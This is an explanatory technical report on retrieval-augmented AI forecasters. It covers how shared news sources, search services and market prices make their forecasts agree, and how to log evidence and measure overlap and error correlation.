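# Shared news sources and agreement among AI forecasters that use search

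## How AI forecasters use search, and where their evidence becomes the same

An AI forecaster is a system that uses a large language model to give a probability for a future event, such as an election result, an interest rate decision or a rocket launch. The model's training text ends at some date, so on its own it has no information about more recent news. Most forecasters therefore search for documents and read them before giving a probability. These systems are called retrieval-augmented forecasters. Developers enter them in public tournaments, researchers compare them with people, and anyone who consults several of them has to decide how to interpret their agreement.

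Suppose that four such forecasters, from four different developers, put the chance of a central bank cutting its main rate next month at 78%, 80%, 80% and 83%. All four explanations rely on one news agency report, in which two unnamed officials call a cut likely. If each forecaster had started from even odds and found independent evidence worth about 4 to 1, the reader could multiply the four ratios and get 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. But if the agency report moved all four, there is only one piece of evidence worth 4 to 1, and the reader should stay near 80%. If the officials were misinformed, all four forecasts contain the same error.

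AI forecasters can also miss the same evidence. Metaculus, a platform where people and bots forecast the same questions, once asked whether one of its own bots would reach the top 100 of a forecasting contest in early 2025. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that the bots answering the question put the chance at 81%, while the Pros, human forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their track records, put it at 0.7%. The Pros had looked up the contest standings, where Metaculus' bots were then 277th and 299th. The bots answering the question had failed to find the standings, the most relevant numbers available, but were still on the right side. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that one of its bots finished 25th against 617 people.

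### Packets, dates and scores

Judging such agreement requires knowing each forecaster's evidence packet, which is the exact text it has in front of it when it forecasts a question, whether original articles or summaries. Shared evidence is anything that appears in the packets of two or more forecasters, including facts, analyses and other people's forecasts. Metaculus surveyed successful bot makers after a tournament in late 2024, and three of the thirteen who responded said their bots checked for related forecasts on Metaculus or on prediction markets.

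In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write a forecast of a yes-or-no event as an estimate of P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and I is the information available before the forecast. Two forecasters with the same I are estimating the same quantity, so if both are competent, their forecasts should be close, even if the information is poor.

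Live questions, which are still unresolved when the forecast is made, take weeks or months to resolve, so developers also run backtests on questions whose answers are already known. In a backtest, the forecaster may use only information from before a cutoff date. This is hard to enforce because search engines' date filters let later material through.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

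Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of questions, f is the forecast, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. Even a forecaster whose 80% is exactly right should expect an average score of 0.16 on such questions, because the event does not happen one time in five. In the rate-cut example, the four forecasters would score between 0.61 and 0.69 if rates were left alone, and the same inaccurate report may be the cause of all four scores.

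### From question to probability

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual design in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They built a news-reading forecaster at Berkeley and backtested it on 914 questions. Their pipeline has several steps, and two forecasters can become similar at any of them.

The system started from the question text. One question in the dataset asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 2023. The background said that SpaceX had received its launch licence and that a frozen valve had stopped an attempt on 17 April. Every forecaster that takes its question from the same page has those facts before it searches. The system also fetched any pages on approved news sites that the background linked to, so articles chosen by the question writer became part of the evidence packet.

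A language model then writes search queries. Halawi and colleagues used two prompts, one that asked for queries directly and one that had the model break the question into sub-questions first. For an election, the first prompt led to searches for polling data, and the second led to searches on campaign finance, economic indicators and geopolitical events. The two sets of queries overlapped little, although the same model wrote both. The prompt evidently has a large effect on the queries, and developers who use the same template and model will tend to send similar searches.

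The queries go to a search index, the set of pages that a search service has collected and can return. The Berkeley group compared five news services and kept two, NewsCatcher and Google News. If a service has never collected an article, every forecaster that depends on that service will miss it. Ranking narrows the results further. For each query, the system took the top ten articles from each service, in the service's default order and in English only. Another forecaster with the same settings would get the same order and also miss local-language coverage.

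Next, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6 based on its title and first 250 words, and the system discarded any article rated 3 or lower. This step could lose a decisive fact that appeared late in a long article. The same model then condensed each remaining article to at most 100 words, and the forecasting models received the 15 most relevant summaries. Those summaries, together with the question and its background, are the evidence packet.

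The system made six forecasts from the same packet. Three came from GPT-4 with different prompts, and three came from a version of GPT-4 that the group had trained further on successful forecasts. The system combined them with a custom trimmed mean, which halves the weight of the forecast farthest from the median and spreads the removed weight over the other five. Many later bots take the median instead. The two methods scored almost the same on the validation questions, 0.1649 for the trimmed mean and 0.1651 for the median. The six forecasts taken individually scored 0.1676.

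Reading one packet of news six times improved the Brier score by less than 0.003. Removing the news had a much larger effect. On the test questions, the score of GPT-4 without the extra training worsened from 0.186 with retrieval to 0.206 without it. The two comparisons use different questions and slightly different systems, so their ratio means little, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the improvement comes mainly from the news itself rather than from repeated readings. In *TimeSeek*, a study of ten models on prediction-market questions, web search improved every model's pooled score but made forecasts worse in 12% of the combinations of model and point in time.

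Two forecasters may also make their forecasts as of the same date. Halawi and colleagues made forecasts for each question as of up to five dates, clustered near its opening. With five dates, the kth falls (D − 1)^(k/5) days after opening, where D is the number of days between opening and scheduled close. For a question open for 70 days, that gives roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. Any other system that adopts this schedule is limited to news published by the same dates.

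### What agentic search has changed

The Berkeley system wrote all its queries before reading any search results. An agentic forecaster works in a loop instead. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the model chooses to search or open a page, adds the result to the information it already has, and chooses again until it issues a forecast. According to Metaculus, the bot that won its spring 2025 tournament, by a developer called Panshul42, searched in six or seven steps using Google results and a tool that copies the text of web pages. It wrote one report on historical rates and another on the particular situation, then drew five forecasts from three or more models. The winner a year later used a more elaborate process. Its maker says it ran several news and web search services in parallel and took screenshots of the pages that would settle each question.

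Iterative search can make agents' evidence more or less alike. Because each query depends on earlier results, a small early difference can send two runs to different pages, even when the agents have identical instructions. But a persistent search is also more likely to reach the page that matters, such as the statistics office's release calendar, and runs that reach it share their most important piece of evidence. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven of the platform's analyses, cites work by Berman in which a supervising model had to settle large disagreements between forecasts in 21% of cases with one-shot search and in 6% with iterative search. Disagreements may have fallen because the runs found the same decisive page, or because they read different pages and were each better informed. The percentages alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

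### The standard Metaculus bot

Metaculus enters its own bots in its tournaments to compare language models, and it entered 65 in spring 2026. Metaculus says the standard procedure is for the bot to search the internet, fill in a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and submit an aggregate of the five forecasts.

In the prompt, the model plays a professional forecaster in a job interview. The prompt contains the question, the background and the resolution criteria, then many paragraphs of news summary introduced by "Your research assistant says:", and finally today's date and some instructions. The model must note the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The instructions also include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. The model then gives its final probability. Apart from the question's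 background, the "research assistant" is the model's only source of current news.

Most of Metaculus's in-house bots get their news from AskNews, a news search service. Metaculus moved all four of its bots there from Perplexity, another search service, in late 2024, and in early 2025 nine of its eleven bots used AskNews. When Metaculus ranked its 65 bots of spring 2026, the top twelve ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and all twelve used AskNews as their news source. Agreement among them would therefore be agreement among twelve models from four companies that shared one news service. The bots' evidence was also more alike because they all had to submit within the hour and a half that each question stayed open. Eleven bots that ran on the model DeepSeek-R1 did use varied research set-ups, and their scores were mostly too close to tell apart.

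Two bots whose names both end in "asknews" share at least an index. Both can find only what AskNews has collected, though different queries may still bring up different articles. This weak form of sharing is also common among outside developers. The Metaculus synthesis lists two frequent combinations among prize winners of autumn 2025: AskNews with Perplexity and a custom page-scraper, and AskNews with Exa and OpenAI's web search. Bots with these two set-ups share AskNews but differ in their other tools.

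Two forecasters are more closely linked when they receive the same articles, though each may pick out different facts from them. The bot pgodzinai, which led the late 2024 tournament, fetched as many AskNews articles as the service allowed and used its own language model to summarise the relevant ones. A rival that used a different summariser on the same articles could easily have emphasised different points. Forecasters can also receive the same article without sharing an index, because many outlets reprint the same agency story.

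Forecasters' evidence is most alike when they read the same summary, because they then share its omissions and mistakes. The five forecasts inside a standard Metaculus bot all draw on one summary, as did the six in the Berkeley system. A single wrong figure can decide a forecast. In late 2024, Metaculus asked whether Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company. The bot Pgodzinai gave Nvidia's value as $1.2 trillion in its comments, when it was $3.6 trillion, and forecast 3%, while the Pros forecast 72%. (Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot's forecast was closer.) If twenty bots had read a summary containing that figure, they might all have forecast close to 3%, which would have looked like a strong consensus.

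A bot's name includes its model and search provider but not the text it received, so readers cannot tell from the names whether two bots read the same summary.

### Three explanations of agreement

Shared evidence is one reason forecasters agree, and researchers can look for it in the packets. If the agency report on the rate cut had never appeared, or had stated the opposite, forecasters that agreed because of it should have changed their forecasts in the same direction.

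AI forecasters may also agree because their models are similar. Language models learn from overlapping text and may weigh the same facts in the same way, even when they read different articles. Developers also tend to choose similar models. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of outside bots after the spring 2026 tournament, the ten best-placed respondents all reported using GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Shared instructions have a similar effect, since a prompt that favours the status quo will push every model given it towards No on a question about sudden change.

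Sometimes forecasters agree because any competent analyst would reach the same answer. Halawi and colleagues' dataset includes the question of whether AI doctors would replace human doctors by the end of 2023, on which the human crowd stayed between 7% and 10%. Ten AI forecasters could all say 5% on such a question even if they had read different newspapers and ran on unrelated models, so their agreement alone is no reason to suspect copying.

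These explanations can all be true at once. The four rate-cut forecasters might have read the same report and run on closely related models, in a month when most economists expected a cut anyway. On other questions, one of the three explanations can be ruled out. The bots gave an 81% chance of a place in the top 100, which was not the obvious answer, since skilled people who had seen the standings gave 0.7%. A Metaculus bot that searched with Exa also reported that it could not find the rankings, so the problem was not specific to AskNews. That bot then argued from the general competitiveness of AI models, and this reasoning may have come from the articles it found or from the model itself.

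## Recording what each forecaster read and measuring the overlap

Published work often leaves out the details readers need to tell these explanations apart. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers that found large gaps, including missing descriptions of the agents' scaffolds, the programs that run a model's searches and pass it the results. The developer has to save the evidence when the forecaster runs. Repeating the searches later is no substitute, because a live search engine changes its results and may stop returning some pages.

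### What to log

A usable log contains, for every forecast:

- each query word for word, with the search provider, its settings and the time of the search
- the addresses that came back, with their ranks
- the text of each page as it stood when the forecaster fetched it
- which pages survived filtering, and why the others did not
- the final evidence packet, including any summaries, the question's background and the output of other tools

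*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a backtest that keeps most of the records needed to measure overlap. Agents built on eight recent models received the same 287 questions, with a forecast date of 1 July 2026, and could search an archive of saved news and a filtered version of the live web. When an agent opens a page, the tool returns the text, its length, the position of the displayed passage and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. Matching hashes mean that two agents had the same version, and the positions show which parts each one saw. The system also logs its filter's decision on every web page. The full traces exceed 100 GB, and the researchers will share them with teams that ask.

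A list of page addresses would not accurately show what these agents read. Their search results show at most 500 characters of each document. With both sources available, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged three searches and 0.8 opened pages per question, so on some questions it had only excerpts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 24 searches and nine opened pages. The same address could appear in both models' logs even if one had read a few sentences and the other the whole article. The list would also include pages that no agent saw, because the filter withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it reviewed in the runs that used web search alone.

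Other parts of the packet have no web address. For example, OpenAI's models ran inside a program, Codex CLI, that added its own text before the question, including the date of the run. Also, the page at an address may have changed since the forecast date. A later section covers the problem this causes for backtests.

### Four levels of overlap

The simplest measure compares addresses, after following redirects and removing tracking codes. The Jaccard index divides the number of addresses that two forecasters share by the number of distinct addresses they have between them:

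J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two forecasters each read ten articles and have four in common, they read 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 distinct articles between them, so their overlap is 4/16 = 0.25.

The Jaccard index ignores order, which matters when a forecaster opens only the first few results. Rank-biased overlap compares the two lists from the top down:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d − 1) × A(d)

Here d is the depth in the list, and A(d) is the number of articles that the two top-d lists share, divided by d. The constant p lies between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the top results. For lists of ten, the sum stops at d = 10, and dividing it by 1 − p^10 gives identical lists a score of 1. With p = 0.9, the overlap is 0.81 if the four common articles in the example take the first four places in both lists, in the same order, and 0.08 if they take the last four. The Jaccard index is 0.25 in both cases.

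Neither measure detects when two newspapers have run the same agency story. To find these cases, the analyst has to group articles by the original report they come from. Two articles belong in one group if they credit the same agency for their main news, if long passages match word for word, or if one names the other as its source. Uncredited rewrites are harder to identify, and the analyst has to compare their quotations and figures. An article that adds its own reporting to an agency story should count in both that story's group and a group of its own. The analyst should set these rules before looking at the forecasts, so that the forecasts cannot influence the grouping.

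Suppose each set of ten articles in the example comes from five original reports, and the two sets have four reports in common. There are then 5 + 5 − 4 = 6 distinct reports, and the overlap is 4/6 = 0.67. This can easily happen when two forecasters use different search providers, and comparing article addresses would then make their evidence look mostly separate when most of it is the same.

Separate reports may repeat the same claim. In the rate-cut example, two newspapers could each interview the same two officials and publish original stories. To measure overlap by claim, the analyst splits each packet into statements that can be true or false on their own, and records each one's subject, value or event, date and source. Two claims match if the subject, the value or event, and the date all agree. The analyst lists contradictions separately, since a packet that gives Nvidia's value as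 $1.2 trillion and one that gives it as $3.6 trillion do not share a claim. If each packet in the example contained twelve claims and nine matched, there would be fifteen distinct claims between them, and the overlap would be 9/15 = 0.60. The analyst could then use the recorded sources to count how many of the nine came from the same officials.

### How often search tools return the same sources

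Audits of search tools mostly find little overlap in the sources they return. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compares Google's ordinary results, the AI Overview for the same search, and the Gemini model. On average, the overview and the ordinary search shared 18% of the sources that either returned. Each tool returned about nine sources, so list length does not explain the low overlap. Two runs of the same tool also differed far less than runs of different tools. Bots that send similar queries to one service should therefore share many more pages than bots that use different services.

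Such percentages depend heavily on the denominator. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews also cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results for health questions. The overviews cited 23,657 sources, the top five results included 14,443, and 6,412 were common to both. The common sources are 27% of the overviews' citations and 20% of all distinct sources. The 20% figure is the Jaccard index, and it is close to the 18% in the other audit.

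Overlap also looks higher when researchers count websites instead of pages, because two tools could both cite Reuters every day without ever citing the same story. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares the 100 websites that each tool cites most often across all queries. AI Overviews and ordinary Google results share 68% of these sites, while Search GPT shares only 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with ordinary results. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compares individual pages, and reports that the overlap between AI Overview links and Google results is below 50% for the top ten results and below 60% for the top 100.

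News sources differ between companies too. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit by Yang of more than 366,000 citations, in which models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google drew on distinct news sources. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that, for Chinese-language queries, a single host accounted for 27.1% of source appearances in Baidu's AI overviews, against 6.6% for the top host in Google's. Two forecasters that relied on Baidu could therefore share much of their evidence even if their queries differed. Many forecasting questions are about subjects that few outlets cover, and different tools may also share sources on these. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which tested five systems on consumer queries, concludes that AI engines rely on concentrated, shared sources for niche entities.

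These studies used mainly consumer, health and general queries, so their numbers may not carry over to forecasting. They also count pages or domains rather than original reports, so they don't estimate how much news is syndicated. A developer can estimate this from the forecasters' own logs by dividing the number of original reports by the number of articles. In the invented example, ten articles came from five reports, so half the articles added no new report.

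Wang and colleagues' backtest gives an indirect hint that different search routes can lead to similar evidence. Of the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, 209 showed no consistent difference in score between the backtest's news archive and its filtered web search. The scores don't show whether the agents found the same reporting by both routes or different evidence that was equally useful.

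### Facts, interpretations and other people's forecasts

The analyst should also label each shared claim as a fact, an interpretation or a forecast, because each type affects agreement differently. Wang and colleagues asked models whether the Bank of Korea would keep its rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. Without search, the models gave this a probability of 60% to 83%. With search, they found a split committee vote, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation, and every model dropped to 30% or lower. The models agreed because they had found the same few facts, and they were right to lower their forecasts, as the bank then raised the rate.

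An analyst's interpretation goes beyond the facts. One column might argue that the split vote makes a rise inevitable, while another economist expects a delay after the same vote. If every packet contains the first column, the forecasters may all adopt its judgement, and a reader could easily think that each had reached it independently. In Wang and colleagues' backtest, search helped little on geopolitical questions and on average made some of the results worse. The group tentatively attributes this to the coverage, which consisted largely of commentary and competing predictions.

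Models that read the same published forecast can adopt its conclusion directly. Wang and colleagues asked models whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. Industry forecasts were well above that figure, and the models put the probability at 72% to 99%. The film took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. In the traces the group examined, models that had found more pessimistic forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes. But models without search also gave probabilities in that range, so the published forecasts cannot fully explain the high probabilities.

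### Market prices and crowd forecasts

Prediction markets are a common source of ready-made forecasts. Traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Forecasting platforms publish similar numbers by combining their users' predictions. Four AI forecasters might have said 40%, 55%, 60% and 80% on their own. If each finds a market price of 70 cents, they might all finish within a few points of 70%, agreeing more closely without having learned anything else about the event.

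Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that AI systems may score well by copying human crowd forecasts. For example, users of Manifold, a prediction platform, had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. An AI forecaster could pick up the crowd's probability from its training text or through search. Copying can also distort scores on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores unresolved questions against human crowd forecasts, because a system could find the current crowd forecast through search and repeat it.

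Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured how much the market price contributes to their system's forecasts. They ran the system on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, with and without search and with and without the price. They blocked the largest market sites, so the agents had the price only when the researchers supplied it.

| Forecast from | Brier score |
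|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model with market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and market price | 0.075 |

Giving the model the price closed about 42% of the gap between the model alone and the model with search. Alur and colleagues attribute this to the price summarising a large amount of relevant information. So a forecaster that has seen only the price and one that has read twenty articles may share much of their evidence even if they have no web addresses in common. The model without search would also have scored better by repeating the price than it did by adjusting it.

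Market prices can enter a packet in several ways. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a planned benchmark that will give models from five companies the same market data along with web search. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cannot open polymarket.com, because the site might contain the answer, but it has a separate tool that returns up to 60 days of price history from before the forecast date. A log of the addresses it opened could therefore contain no market page even when its packet included market prices. News articles also quote market prices, bookmakers' odds and surveys of economists.

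The analyst can find these numbers by searching the stored text and tool outputs for the names of markets, bookmakers and forecasting platforms, and for phrases such as "implied odds" or "traders expect" near a percentage. A person or a model then reads each passage and notes the number, its source and its date. Saving the market's own price at the time of the search also lets the analyst calculate how far each forecast is from that price.

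A forecast can be close to the market price without having been copied from it. On 1,750 markets that were still open, Alur and colleagues found that turning on search reduced the average squared difference between their system's forecasts and the price from 0.0910 to 0.0522, or from a typical gap of about 30 percentage points to about 23. They had blocked the main market sites in both conditions. The agents may have read the same news as the traders, or found articles that quoted the price. Finding out which would require checking the stored packets.

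The first step in removing prediction-market prices is to block the sites that publish them. Wang and colleagues block 14 such domains and check each address before and after redirects. Their filter still allows forecasts in ordinary articles published before the forecast date, because a person forecasting at the time could have read them. To remove these too, the developer has to cut the sentences that contain them, keep the surrounding facts, and save both the original and edited versions. Wang and colleagues also instruct the model not to use prediction-market probabilities, but the instruction does not remove any that are already in the packet.

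Removing market prices makes it easier to see whether forecasters agree for other reasons, but it may also make their forecasts worse, as the table suggests. Paleka and colleagues propose scoring each system by how much it improves on the crowd's forecast, so that benchmarks could openly give everyone the price. Agreement can also be judged relative to the price. If the market stands at 70%, forecasts of 71% and 72% add little information to the price, while forecasts of 87% and 89% suggest that both forecasters have found information the price doesn't reflect or have made the same mistake.

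### What overlap cannot show

A high overlap does not mean that the shared articles affected the forecasts. Two packets might share fourteen background pieces while each model based its answer on a fifteenth article that was missing from the other packet. Testing whether an article affected a forecast requires changing the packet and running the forecaster again, as a later section describes.

Overlap between whole packets can also be low when forecasters share a claim that matters a great deal, because that claim is only one among many. Wang and colleagues asked whether India's space agency would launch its uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission by 15 September, which it did not. All eight models gave this a probability of at most 40% with the archive alone, but four rose to between 50% and 75% with web search alone. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, cited a ground-station window that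 had circulated on social media and gave it more weight than newer guidance from the head of the programme.

Overlap measures also ignore everything that neither forecaster found. Models also forecast whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. Search lowered every model's probability, to at most 35% when both sources were available. In the traces that Wang and colleagues examined, the models had found the long production timeline of a gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin. Comparing the articles they found would not have revealed that they had missed a $1 coin, which the Mint released on an unannounced fast track.

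One way to look for such gaps is to grade each packet on how informative it is about the question. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) includes a scale from 0 to 3 that can be used for this. It rates a whole collection of articles by how far they would move a competent forecaster from even odds. A 0 means the articles contain no useful signal, and a 3 means at least one essentially answers the question. If two packets have no articles in common but both score 0, any agreement between the forecasters must have come from something other than the news they found.

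The analyst can also list the most important evidence for a question before opening any packet, such as the latest official figure, the date of the next decision and the decision-maker's latest statement, and then mark which items each packet contains. For the Metaculus question about its own bot, the current contest standings would have been at the top of the list. The marks would have shown, before the question resolved, that no bot's packet contained them.

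## Measuring how far forecasts and reasoning agree

Stored packets show what the forecasters read. The analyst also has to compare the probabilities they gave and the reasons behind them. The four rate-cut forecasts lie between 78% and 83%, which most people would call close agreement. For several hundred questions, the analyst needs a number that summarizes agreement, and the usual measures can give very different impressions of the same forecasts.

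### Three ways to compare probabilities

The mean absolute gap is the average difference between two forecasters' probabilities, regardless of which is higher. It is easy to understand, but it treats gaps of the same size alike. Forecasts of 78% and 83% are 5 percentage points apart, and so are forecasts of 1% and 6%, although 1% means odds of 99 to 1 against and 6% means only about 16 to 1. The average can also hide a few large disagreements among many small ones, so the analyst should list the largest gaps as well.

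Correlation measures whether two forecasters' probabilities rise and fall together from question to question. It misses constant differences, so two forecasters who are always 20 points apart in the same direction have a correlation of 1. It also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose two forecasters each miss the best available probability by random, unrelated amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the best available probability is 20% for half the questions and 80% for the other half, their forecasts correlate at 0.90. If it is 40% and 60% instead, the correlation drops to 0.50, although the average gap between the forecasts is the same. Any competent forecasters will therefore look similar on a question set with many obvious answers.

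Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each forecast with the midpoint of the two:

m = (f_A + f_B) / 2

KL(f‖m) = f ln(f/m) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − m))

JS = ½ KL(f_A‖m) + ½ KL(f_B‖m)

Here f_A and f_B are the two forecasts, and KL measures how far a forecast is from their midpoint. The divergence is 0 for identical forecasts and about 0.69 when one forecaster says 0% and the other 100%. A gap of five percentage points gives a divergence of 0.0020 for forecasts of 78% and 83%, and about five times as much, 0.0102, for 1% and 6%. The measure is therefore useful when small probabilities matter, and it also works for questions with more than two possible answers. But most readers will find the values hard to interpret, and a few near-certain forecasts can dominate the average. Some researchers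 use base-2 logarithms, which make every value 1.44 times larger.

All three measures ignore accuracy. Two forecasters that answer 50% to everything have a gap and a divergence of zero.

### Rerun noise as the yardstick

A 6-point gap between two systems' forecasts means little if each system's forecast changes by 6 points when it runs again. Forecasts can change between runs because language models generate text partly at random, small numerical differences in the computation can change the output, and a repeated search may return different pages. Aitchison and colleagues kept the search results constant by saving the evidence in fixed prompts beforehand. They collected three forecasts from each of five models on each of 113 Metaculus questions from 2025.

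An analyst can measure rerun noise in the same way, by running each forecaster at least three times on its saved packet. If a system normally submits the median of five forecasts, each rerun should include all five. The analyst can then subtract the noise from the gap between two systems:

D² = G_AB − ½ (G_AA + G_BB)

G_AB is the average squared gap between a run of system A and a run of system B. G_AA and G_BB are the average squared gaps between two runs of the same system. D is the typical difference between the systems after removing rerun noise. If single runs of the two systems typically differ by 8 points and reruns of each system by 5, then G_AB is 0.0064 and G_AA and G_BB are both 0.0025, so D² = 0.0064 − 0.0025 = 0.0039 and D is about 6 points. If reruns also differ by 8 points, there is no evidence that the systems differ.

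Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while forecasts from Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting were further away. If all five models received the same fixed prompts, as the description suggests, these differences cannot come from different evidence. Some of Grok 4's distance may be noise, though, because a model whose answers vary a lot from run to run will differ from every other model. Comparing Grok 4's three runs with each other would show how much of the distance is noise.

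### Why errors correlate when forecasters share no mistake

Once questions have resolved, researchers often correlate the forecasters' errors instead of their forecasts. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 80% has an error of −0.2 if the event happens and +0.8 if it does not. Both forecasters' errors on a question are calculated from the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlate.

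Let q be the best probability that anyone could give with the available information, and suppose that each forecaster gives q plus some noise of its own:

f_A = q + n_A

f_B = q + n_B

The noise terms average zero, have the same variance s², and are unrelated to each other, to q and to the outcome o. The two forecasters therefore share no mistake. Their errors are:

f_A − o = (q − o) + n_A

f_B − o = (q − o) + n_B

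The term q − o is the outcome noise, and it is the same in both lines. For a single question its variance is q(1 − q), and v is the average of this over all the questions. Because the noise terms are unrelated, the covariance of the two errors is v, while each error has variance v + s². The correlation between the errors is therefore:

correlation = v / (v + s²)

A question set where the best probabilities are all near 18% or 82% has v of about 0.15. If each forecaster's noise has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the correlation between their errors is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.15²) = 0.87. With 5 points of noise it is 0.98, and with no noise, when both forecasters give the best probabilities, it is 1. A rising error correlation may therefore simply mean that forecasters are becoming more accurate.

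This problem does not arise when questions have fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This happened more often when the models were individually accurate, or when they had the same developer or base architecture. Forecasts cannot be sorted into right and wrong in this way, because 80% may have been the correct probability even if the event did not happen.

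Models also share real mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests models on rough numerical estimates, which have fixed true values and so no outcome noise. The models' average errors on each item still correlated at 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, or at 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. The random variation between runs of one model was almost uncorrelated, so averaging more runs would not have removed the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of items, and removing them made little difference.

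### Three models on 568 Metaculus questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured error correlation for yes-or-no forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025, giving one probability per question. Their errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77.

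The models had no search tool, so agreement this high can occur without a common search service. They did share some evidence, because each prompt contained the question's title and background text.

The models ran in 2025, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. Removing these 154 questions left 414, on which the average correlation was 0.78. The rule also removes questions that were just easy, and it keeps those whose answers leaked to only one or two models. The published scores are also not fully consistent with the rule. GPT-4o scored 0.183 on all the questions and 0.242 on the remaining 414, so it must have averaged about 0.024 on the removed ones, but the rule allows an average of at most 0.0025 on those. Missing forecasts might explain the discrepancy.

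Spiro concludes that the three models function as a single oracle with noise. The derivation above suggests checking how much of the 0.77 could come from outcome noise. Spiro did not make this calculation, but the published scores allow a rough version. A forecaster's error variance is its Brier score minus the square of its mean error:

| Model | Brier score | Mean error | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
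| GPT-4o | 0.183 | +0.118 | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | +0.071 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | +0.140 | 0.162 |

The average error variance is about 0.16. The human crowd on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If the crowd's forecasts were the best available probabilities, v would be about 0.084, and outcome noise alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 (0.084 / 0.16).

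The same numbers give a rough estimate of how similar the models' own mistakes were. A correlation of 0.77 and an error variance of 0.1625 imply a covariance of 0.125. Subtracting the outcome noise from both leaves a covariance of 0.041 and a variance of 0.079, so the models' deviations from the best forecast would correlate at about 0.5. On this estimate, the models share mistakes, but fewer than the 0.77 correlation would imply.

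Both estimates depend on v, which is probably below 0.084 because the crowd's own mistakes raise its Brier score. If v were 0.05, outcome noise would account for a correlation of only 0.3, and the models' own deviations would correlate at 0.67. The calculation also assumes that the models' deviations are unrelated to the outcome, which is false wherever a model remembered the answer.

The estimates also depend on whose information q is based on. Here, q reflects what the crowd knew, and the crowd could follow the news, while the models had only the background text and their training. Errors caused by news that all three models lacked therefore count as shared mistakes. If q were the best forecast possible from the models' own information, v could be larger than 0.084, and outcome noise could account for more than half of the correlation.

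The mean errors are better evidence of a shared mistake. The correlation leaves them out because it subtracts each model's average first. All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 points. With v at 0.084 and 568 questions, chance in the outcomes would typically shift these averages by only about 1 point.

### Is 0.77 high by human standards?

Spiro writes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and that the models' correlation is therefore about three to five times higher. Spiro cites *The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014), which is about judgments of facts such as the next quarter's unemployment rate. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an earlier draft of that paper, used 31,700 laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of economic indicators.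 None of these were probabilities for yes-or-no events.

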